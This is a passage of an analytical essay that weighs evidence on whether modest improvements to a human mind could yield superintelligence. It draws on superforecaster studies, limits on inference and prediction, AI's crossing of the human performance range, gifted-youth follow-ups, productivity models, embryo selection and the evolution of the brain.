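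*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The best training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

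The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

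Training improved accuracy a little, and working in teams improved it more. The superforecasters were well ahead of everyone else, and their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as untrained individuals' last-week forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 65% would score 0.25. The untrained individuals' score of 0.46 corresponds to a probability of 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

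These figures also reveal a mistake in the literature on superintelligence. Sotala writes that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for other forecasters, and had improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. The first two numbers come from *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner. But 0.07 is the score for forecasts made in the last week of a question, when much of the uncertainty had gone and everybody scored better. The superforecasters did very well in their second year, but they did not cut their errors by nearly three quarters. Sotala also puts the benefit of teams at 0.02 to 0.08 at the end of the second year, but that range matches the first-week scores. The last-week scores give 0.08 to 0.10.

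A better measure of the superforecasters' advantage is how far ahead they could predict. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports, citing Tetlock's book, that they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than regular forecasters predicted events 100 days away. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their advantage.

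Sotala also repeats a well-known claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, though he warns that it rests on an unnamed source in a newspaper column. The essay *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* once made a similar claim about superforecasters, but now attributes the result to the project's best method of combining many people's forecasts. The revised claim is therefore about a crowd and an algorithm, not a single person like the engineer.

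### Intelligence, effort or training?

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined what distinguished the accurate forecasters among the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The last column of the table gives the squared correlations.

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | 24% |
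| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 1% |
| Everything together | 0.64 | 41% |

The shares overlap, so they add up to more than the total. At first sight, effort matters far more than intelligence. In the second year, each superforecaster made about 740 forecasts, nearly eight on each of 95 questions, while a member of an ordinary team made about 100.

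But people who update often do better partly because their questions are easier, since someone who revises a forecast in a question's last week knows more than someone who doesn't. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of intelligence, teams and training remained. Intelligence probably also matters more than it appears to in the table. The volunteers had university degrees and did about as well as MIT students on one of the reasoning tests, and a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are similar. If they varied only two thirds as much in intelligence as the general population does, a correlation of 0.22 among them would be about 0.32 in the population.

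Even 0.32 is a modest correlation, and practice seemed to weaken the link. Scores on a test of abstract puzzles correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. Some of the best forecasters in the world are clever, but not exceptionally so. According to Tetlock and Gardner's book, regular forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the population, and superforecasters higher than about 80%.

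Sotala also uses the superforecasters to argue that considering a few more variables is valuable. He reasons that they can't have considered vastly more factors than everyone else, because they had no special expertise and little time per question. One of his examples suggests a different explanation for their success. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, had to predict whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first looked up whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there and investigated each in turn: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian enemy might have, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Because Flack had divided the question into parts he could research separately, he didn't need to hold everything in mind at once.

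The superforecasters' environment helped them too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates. If the engineer stopped making reasoning errors but worked alone and updated no more often than before, the fairest estimate of her gain would start from the effect of training, which lowered first-week scores from 0.46 to 0.42. She might gain several times as much, because a short course removes only some of people's errors. But superforecasters also outperform ordinary forecasters because they put in a great deal of work and have helpful teammates, and the thought experiment gives her neither advantage.

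### Intelligent people who don't think

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades studying why intelligent people reason badly, a condition he calls "dysrationalia". One of his favourite examples is a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, but Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but more than 80% of people say there isn't enough information, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

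Almost anyone can follow this explanation, so the puzzle isn't too hard for people's working memory. They don't work through the two cases unless something prompts them to. Stanovich argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they know careful reasoning is needed. Rationality also requires noticing when it is needed, and knowing the right rules, such as those of probability. In experiments with Richard West, he found that more intelligent students were hardly any better at avoiding some biases, including judging arguments by whether they already agreed with them.

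The two abilities still overlap a good deal. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a broad test of rational thinking in 2016, its scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. So the engineer's third enhancement would be partly separate from the intelligence that IQ tests measure, and partly something she already has more of than most people. The separate part is largely habits and knowledge, which schools can teach. Teaching them widely would probably do a lot of good, but it is hard to see why it would produce a superintelligence.

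### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for better reasoning in a 2008 essay, "That Alien Message". He says that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", and might need only the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass was bent. He leads up to this claim with a story about people with an average IQ of 140 who see the stars flicker and work out that the flickering encodes a series of pictures from beings outside their universe, which turns out to be a simulation. From a handful of pictures they deduce a great deal about the outside world and its physics, and they eventually use this knowledge to escape.

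Critics often overlook Yudkowsky's qualification in this sentence that general relativity would be under consideration but "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He needed the qualification because the video couldn't favour Einstein over Newton. Between the first frame and the third, an apple falls about two centimetres, and the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom.

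Two frames show that the apple is moving, and a third shows that it is speeding up. Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner can learn a great deal from a little evidence if none of it is wasted. An ideal yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so twenty such observations can single out one hypothesis in a million. A webcam frame contains several million bits of data, and the basic laws of physics can be written very briefly.

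*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, gives the most useful reply. Some information is not in the data. If a man says that the first of his three siblings is male and the second female, no intelligence could deduce the sex of the third. The essay doubts that three pictures of an apple contain enough information to reveal gravity, but grants this for the sake of argument, because its main objection is to the amount of work involved. In a reasonable time, a mind can usually find only a small part of what follows from the data. Intelligent systems are fast because they reuse patterns they have already learned. A mind that knew nothing would first have to build those patterns, one on top of another, and if the right patterns were built in, they would have had to come from somewhere.

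The dispute therefore depends on three premises: that the pictures contain the information, that a mind could extract it with a feasible amount of computation, and that it could do so without already knowing a lot about the world. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner satisfies the second by definition. The reply is convincing about real minds that start from nothing, but it doesn't show how many steps the discovery would take, and its author admits that the number might be quite small. It also doesn't show that people are near the limit. Einstein needed very little new data for general relativity. He had its central physical idea in 1907, but he needed about three years from 1912 to work out the equations, using mathematics that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier and that his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn. His case supports both Yudkowsky's view that scientists could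 get more out of their evidence and the critic's view that doing so takes a great deal of work and borrowed knowledge.

The story combines the effects of better reasoning and more time. By the end, three days have passed for the beings outside and half a billion years for the people decoding their message, a time advantage the engineer doesn't have.

### Perfect reasoning needs too much computation

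Applying Bayes's rule to one disease and one test takes a few seconds. The work grows quickly when many uncertain things affect each other. Suppose the engineer considers 30 possible faults in a bridge, each either present or absent. The faults form about a billion combinations, and she may need the probability of every one to weigh a new observation exactly. With 300 possible faults, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

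She can avoid most of this work if the problem has a simple structure. For example, fast methods give exact answers when each fault depends directly on only one other. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general, so no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP. That would give fast solutions to thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the answer with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

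Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that such results apply to every possible reasoner. But they are easy to overstate because they concern the worst cases. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and says that solving it for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe. Checking every route would take that long, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved that no other was shorter, using methods that let them ignore nearly all the alternatives. A better reasoner may likewise do very well on most of the problems it meets.

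The results show that "weighs evidence without error" could describe two very different people. The first makes none of the mistakes that psychologists have catalogued, and gives sensible approximate answers. Becoming like her would be a modest enhancement, and some superforecasters may already be close. The second always reaches exactly the conclusion that the evidence supports, which nobody could achieve by adjusting one faculty of a human mind. She would also have to see every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she would know whether a mathematical conjecture followed from the axioms as soon as she understood it.

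### How far ahead can anyone see?

Even an ideal reasoner would need data, and in chaotic systems, where small errors keep doubling, the amount needed grows very fast as the forecast gets longer. If the error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, the forecast stays useful for *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days, where *E* is the largest error a useful forecast can have. Forecasting *d* days further ahead requires halving the initial error. If the errors are random and the forecaster reduces them by averaging, each halving takes four times as many measurements, so forecasting 10*d* days further ahead takes about a million times as many.

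Weather forecasters face a similar problem. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making today's measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, and that no method could extend them beyond about two weeks. Better reasoning still helps within that limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast, an AI model trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of the measures its developers tested, without any new instruments.

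Predictions about politics, which has no agreed equations, also become less accurate the further ahead they look. In Tetlock's earlier research on experts, accuracy approached chance at three to five years. He found no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", as AI Impacts quotes him. Some subjects change more slowly. In a later study of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists had some ability to predict which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even over 25 years.

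Surprises can defeat good reasoning over much shorter periods. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such deadly clashes had happened before, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the untrained individuals' 1.31. Sotala notes that superforecasters can't predict shocks such as the September 11 attacks either, but can often predict what governments will do next.

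Raye points out that no amount of passive data can distinguish between certain causal explanations, so even a superintelligence would have to intervene. If the engineer finds that the bridges inspected most often also have the most reported cracks, frequent inspection may reveal more cracks, or cracks may lead to more inspections. She could inspect some randomly chosen bridges more often, but she would have to wait for the results, as anyone would. Still, Raye thinks that better use of the computers and data we already have could produce an enormous amount of knowledge, and doesn't conclude that a superintelligence would be weak.

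### AI forecasters

Language models have read far more than any superforecaster and can keep applying Bayes's rule long after a person would get bored. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well they predict events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Its scores run from 0 to 1, while the original Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

In the first results, published in 2024, the best model scored 0.122, about the same as members of the public, and superforecasters scored 0.096. In October 2025, the institute published new scores, adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. These scores correspond to giving the right answer a probability of about 64%, 68% and 72%. The institute projected that the best models would match the superforecasters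 around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Systems built around several models were already doing well against people. One from the British company Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in the summer of 2025.

The models' forecasting improved by a steady 0.016 points a year, while their scores on mathematics exams rose sharply. One likely reason is that developers train models on answers that a computer can check immediately, whereas a forecast about next year takes a year to check. Another likely reason is that part of the remaining error is due to chance, which better reasoning cannot remove.

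A model that only matched the superforecasters would still be more useful than any one of them. It could forecast thousands of questions a day, while a person, who has to sleep, can follow only a few. It could also revise every forecast each time the news changed, and in the Good Judgment Project, frequent revision was the factor most closely correlated with accuracy.

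## How much more does a somewhat smarter mind achieve?

People already differ widely in general ability, so comparing them gives some idea of what an enhanced mind could do. Suppose one of the three enhancements raised the engineer's general ability by 10 or 20 IQ points. She might then achieve slightly more, or vastly more. Writers on superintelligence have drawn opposite conclusions from the same human differences. Some think all human minds are so alike that a small improvement would take her past the best of them. Others think the gap between an ordinary mind and Einstein's is large, and that a small improvement would close only a little of it.

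### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, describes two diagrams of intelligence from his lectures. The first is a line from the village idiot to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point just beyond them, and continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky places the two men so close together because their brains have all the same parts. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, "engine tweaks" in Yudkowsky's words, but a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

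If a few tweaks separate the village idiot from Einstein, a few more might produce someone as far above Einstein as he was above the idiot. And an AI that reached the idiot's level might pass Einstein's almost at once. Both conclusions assume that when two brains have similar designs, it is easy to get from one's performance to the other's.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this assumption. She suggests that the cleverest people may simply be better copies of a design that everyone shares. Her analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. If you are building your own car and it is still slightly slower than the slowest of these, reaching two miles an hour doesn't mean it will soon go hundreds. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's work because it is a faulty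 copy of a fast car that somebody has already designed, whereas your car might need two centuries. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet nobody could tell from AI passing the level of a dead human years ago how soon it would pass a living one.

She attributes the bad copies to harmful mutations. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them slowly, so people always carry some. Suppose everyone is born with one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of surviving children by 1%. A mutation then lasts about 100 generations on average, and people carry about 100 of them, with an SD of about 10. Someone three SDs luckier than average carries about 70, and someone three SDs unluckier carries about 130. This spread would exist whether a better design was easy or impossible to find, so it isn't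 evidence for either.

Some genetic evidence supports this account. David Hill and colleagues estimated in 2018 that common genetic variants explain about 23% of the differences in intelligence between people, and that variants that standard tests detect poorly, many of them rare, explain another 31%. Harmful mutations tend to be rare because selection keeps removing them.

One of Grace's readers suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. Grace replied that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken examples of it. The engineer, however, probably is a slightly broken example of a good design, so repairing her faults could make her cleverer without anyone inventing anything. But there would eventually be no faults left to repair, and Grace's argument gives no reason to think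 that improving the design itself would be either easy or hard.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's diagram measures similarity of design, but people look much further apart when measured by performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Human bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

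We can also measure the range by how long AI took to cross it. If the range were as narrow as the diagram suggests, AI should have gone from beginner to champion very quickly.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
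| Classifying images | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher can expect about ten times the opponent's score. A 1957 program was rated about 800, typical of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the first program to exceed the highest rating any human has ever had did so in 2006, at 2,902. Program ratings rose by an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, while computers became exponentially faster. By July 2020 the best program was 676 points above the best human rating, a gap of about a third of the whole human range.

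The figure for Go comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), which counts from 1987, by which time programs could beat human beginners, to 2017, when AlphaGo became the best player in the world. The figure for StarCraft comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and the figure for images comes from AI Impacts (2020).

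In a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander said he had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he tried to explain how both could be right. He suggested that our brains might be built for other things, so that playing chess with one is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game. Even if the computer is extremely powerful, the calculator will be slow, and some people will build much better ones than others. Alexander thought this couldn't explain why self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best, because driving uses abilities that brains evolved to have. He also considered that AI might be far above us in some parts of a task and far below us in others, but he found it surprising that the average would so often fall within the human range.

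Alexander thought the explanation that best fit the data was that the human range is enormous, perhaps because humans are so far beyond other animals that someone can be much worse than Einstein and still better than a chimpanzee. (*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that much of that lead may come from language.) He called this explanation shocking and was not sure he believed it. Some of his readers pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and computers at tasks where both have a chance. This explains why the two often seem close, but not why AI then takes decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

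Mathematics took less time. In 2022, Google's PaLM still failed many school problems even when it wrote out its reasoning. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models solved the major open problems within the next year and a half. Language models went from school mathematics to the top of the human range in under five years. If we count from the first program that could prove theorems, in 1956, reaching the top of the range took 70 years.

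AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess and Go, and that was a poor guide to how long it would take in mathematics. The quicker crossing in mathematics doesn't show that the human range is narrow, because the time also depends on how fast AI is improving, and companies spent far more on language models than anybody ever spent on chess programs.

We can't predict what an implant would do from any of these figures, because a chess beginner is mainly someone who hasn't practised. Much of the gap between a rating of 800 and the human record of 2,882 comes from learned patterns. The engineer needs to know how much more people achieve when they have better brains but the same opportunities to learn.

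### Fifty years of very clever children

The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in the early 1970s. According to *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016), Stanley wanted to improve on a famous study by Lewis Terman, who had selected children with high IQs in the 1920s and followed their careers. Terman had turned down William Shockley, whose IQ of 129 was too low, and Luis Alvarez. Shockley later shared a Nobel Prize in physics for inventing the transistor, and Alvarez also won one.

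Stanley gave 12- to 14-year-olds the mathematics section of the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people aged 16 to 18. The cleverest children all get nearly everything right on a test for their own age, so it takes a harder test to tell them apart.

In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants who had scored in the top 1% into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores at age 13, and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which under 2% earn a doctorate, about 1% hold a patent and under 1% publish a scientific paper. The top quarter did better still on all three measures, and was also more likely to have an income in the country's top 5%. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter's average IQ is only about 11 points higher than the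 bottom quarter's.

The study and a similar one at Duke University also followed children who had scored in the top 0.01%, or one in 10,000. According to *The talented 1 in 10,000*, a blog post by the physicist Stephen Hsu, about 2% of the general population have doctorates, including medical and law degrees, compared with 22% of the top 1% and 44% of the top 0.01%. On a bell curve, the average IQs of the last two groups are about 20 points apart, so an extra 20 points went with twice the chance of a doctorate. In the Duke group, 37% earned doctorates. Between 9% and 15% of these children later held a patent.

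The difference is smaller for tenure at a research university. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of participants in the top 1% had tenure four decades after they took the test. In the top 0.01%, 7.5% of Stanley's group and 4.3% of Duke's had it, but these two groups were about ten years younger, and some members may have got tenure later.

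*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tests whether higher ability helps only by getting people into good universities. It compares people whose highest degree was the same. At each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that 18 participants got tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at one of the top 50 American universities. Their mathematics scores at 13 averaged 697, when 700 was enough to put a child in the top 0.01%, though one of them had scored 580.

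These studies probably overstate what ability does by itself. A reader commenting on Steve Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one of the studies had some form of accelerated schooling, so they had better opportunities as well as more ability. Acceleration does seem to matter, since Clynes reports that children who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than similarly clever children who didn't.

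Some evidence also points the other way. Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, looked at men already taking doctorates in science and engineering. Those in the bottom quarter on the mathematics section of the entrance exam were more likely to finish than those in the top quarter, who had scored about 140 points higher. One likely reason is that universities admit people with low scores only if they are impressive in other ways, such as unusual determination. This can hide the benefit of ability among those admitted, and it also shows that other qualities can make up for a lower score.

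On the most generous assumptions, doubling the engineer's working memory would give her an IQ of 166, which is typical of the top 0.01%. One person in those groups holds 43 patents, another has argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and a third earns over $100,000 a year at poker. They are accomplished, but more than half have no doctorate, and nobody thinks they endanger humanity. The engineer would also lack their early start, since she would reach this level at 40, with the habits and knowledge she had built up over her career before the enhancement.

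### Do gains multiply, or does the weakest link decide?

Small differences in ability could still produce large differences in achievement if they multiply. Shockley, whom Terman had turned down, proposed this in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He counted the publications of scientists at several large laboratories and found that a few people published many times as much as most of their colleagues. He suggested that to publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit it, and persist in making changes. If output is the product of these eight factors, someone who is 50% better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

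In the alternative model, the weakest factor limits how much someone produces. A scientist who never finishes writing anything up will publish nothing, however brilliant her ideas are. The table shows how much more someone who starts with eight equally strong factors would produce under each model.

| Improvement | Output if factors multiply | Output if the weakest factor sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
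| One factor 50% better | 1.5 times | No change |
| Four factors 50% better | 5.1 times | No change |
| All eight factors 50% better | 25.6 times | 1.5 times |

Modest enhancement yields the figure of 26 only if it improves every factor at once. If the engineer's enhancement improves a single factor by 50%, she produces at most 50% more, even in the model that favours her. She would gain more if one faculty contributed to several factors. More working memory might help her find problems, solve them and recognise good results, and if each improved by 50%, she would be 3.4 times as productive. It is harder to see how more working memory would make her more willing to revise a paper repeatedly.

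One prediction that might distinguish the models is that extra ability should stop mattering above some level, because something else then limits what people achieve. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little consistent evidence for such a threshold, which many people believe lies at an IQ of about 120. Several studies that reported a threshold were small, and their estimates of where it lies differed. The results for the top 1% are also evidence against it.

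However, a weakest-link model doesn't require a threshold in the population. If ability is the weakest factor for some people and determination for others, cleverer groups will do better on average, even though many of their members gain nothing from being cleverer. Wai and Brown also describe studies in which people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely achieved much creatively later, and neither did many with high ability. This fits a weakest-link model, but it also fits a model that multiplies the factors, since a product is small whenever one of its factors is small.

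The strength of the link between intelligence and creative achievement is more informative. Wai and Brown put the correlation at 0.16, or 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurement. If eight independent factors mattered equally and nothing else did, each would have a correlation of 1/√8, or 0.35, with the logarithm of output. We would expect a correlation of 0.2 with 25 such factors, or with fewer factors and a lot of luck. The studies mostly relied on self-reported achievements and left out the most gifted people, so the true correlation may be higher. But it would have to be much higher for general intelligence to be the main thing that determines how much people achieve.

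Shockley's skewed distribution is weaker evidence for multiplication than it seems. Scientists who succeed early get better jobs, more money and more assistants, which help them succeed again, so a small early advantage or good luck can also produce a tenfold difference. AI Impacts cites Shockley for the claim that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, but it warns that such gaps may reflect learning and other skills more than general ability.

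On balance, the data fit some kind of multiplicative model better than a strict weakest-link model, because more ability keeps helping at levels where one would expect other factors to have become the limit. But there are many factors, and most of them aren't intelligence. The only direct test would be to improve one factor in a group of scientists and leave the others alone, and nobody has done that. Until someone does, the fairest guess is that the engineer's output would rise by roughly the size of the improvement, or a few times that if the improved faculty contributes to several parts of her work.

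### Choosing among embryos

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a way to get many small improvements at once. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so a clinic could add up these effects for each embryo and implant the one with the highest total. This shows what might happen if small changes add up, although it is not a modest enhancement of one faculty and can't help anyone already born.

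| Selection | Maximum gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Under 130 |

The first four rows assume that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with an SD of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, or 11.5 points. The best of a hundred is 2.51 SDs above it, so 90 more embryos add only seven points. The gain from choosing the best of ten would be about as large as the IQ gap between the bottom and top quarters of the top 1%.

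The last two rows require a technique that nobody has used in people. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, fitting several generations into a few years. Some people hope to use this technique to raise a generation of extremely clever researchers who could help make advanced AI safe.

The SD of 7.5 assumes a nearly perfect genetic test, one that captures half of the variance in IQ across the population. If a test captures a share *R*² of that variance, the predicted scores of siblings have an SD of about 15 × √(*R*²/2), because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among strangers. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and built a predictor that captured at most 5.2% of the variance. With that predictor, the SD falls to 2.4 points and the gain from ten embryos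 to 3.7. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that couples could expect a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. They also checked predictions of height in large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score usually wasn't the tallest.

Predictors have improved since then. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to rank embryos by predicted IQ and claimed an average gain of more than six points. With ten embryos, this would require a predictor that explained about 14% of the variance in IQ among people raised in similar homes. Predictors often seem more accurate than they are because parents pass on both their genes and their home environment. A child of professors, for example, may have both a high genetic score and a house full of books. This part of a predictor's accuracy doesn't help parents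 choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home.

Hsu has made a far larger claim, that genetic engineering could eventually produce people 100 SDs above the average. If 10,000 variants affected intelligence equally, and each person had an even chance of getting the better version of each, people would have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with an SD of 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 SDs.

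The estimate of an IQ of 1,000 assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in combinations that have never existed. Geneticists measure each variant's effect in ordinary people, who have a mix of better and worse variants. Two variants that each speed up the same process may do little more together than either does alone. Others may help when a person has a few of them but cause harm when a person has many. Some variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with a higher risk of autism. No existing test could confirm an IQ of 1,000.

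Extrapolation far beyond the natural range has worked for some traits. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed of chicken and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the old breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the new one 4.2. Breeders had produced this difference by repeatedly selecting among small inherited variations, so additive effects can move a trait far beyond its original range. Weight is easier to measure than intelligence, though, and breeders who selected for it didn't get legs and hearts strong enough for the larger bodies. Modern meat chickens are therefore prone to lameness and heart failure.

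## What does evolution show about how easily minds can be improved?

Natural selection produced the human brain from one about the size of a chimpanzee's, and both sides of the dispute cite this history as evidence. People who expect small changes to bring large gains point out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Those who expect small gains ask why evolution hasn't already given us a better memory if one is so useful and so easy to add.

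### From an ape's brain to ours

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The usual averages, about 1,350 and 390 cubic centimetres, give a ratio of three and a half. Either increase is small compared with the difference in what the two species have achieved, and Yudkowsky infers that large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. If each step up in intelligence had required a brain ten times larger, a 3.5-fold increase would have produced only about half a step.

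But he thinks better wiring, rather than size, explains most of the difference between apes and humans. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if an enlarged ape brain were enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved sooner. He argues that the growth in size shows how valuable the better wiring was.

An animal has limited energy, and natural selection tends to divide it so that a little more would do about as much good in the brain as in the immune system. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation rewires it to do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. But our ancestors' brains grew. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases total use, as when more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.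 Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring increased the benefit of additional brain tissue.

In a simple model where the benefit of thinking grows with the square root of the amount of thinking done, each extra unit of thinking is worth less than the last, but making the wiring twice as efficient still doubles the best brain size. If the benefit grows only with the logarithm, the best size stays the same, and if it levels off completely, the brain should shrink. So if better wiring made brains grow, the returns on thinking may have diminished, but not very steeply. Brains may also have grown because energy became easier to get as our ancestors learned to hunt and cook. In the logarithmic case, halving the effort of getting energy doubles the best size without any change in wiring.

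Yudkowsky also argues from the speed at which mutations spread. A new mutation that increases surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do it. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 people, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the time is over two million years. If later improvements to our ancestors' brains had helped only a hundredth as much as earlier ones, few would have spread. Yudkowsky allows for one exception, since a tiny mental advantage could have brought many extra children if people competed for the cleverest mates.

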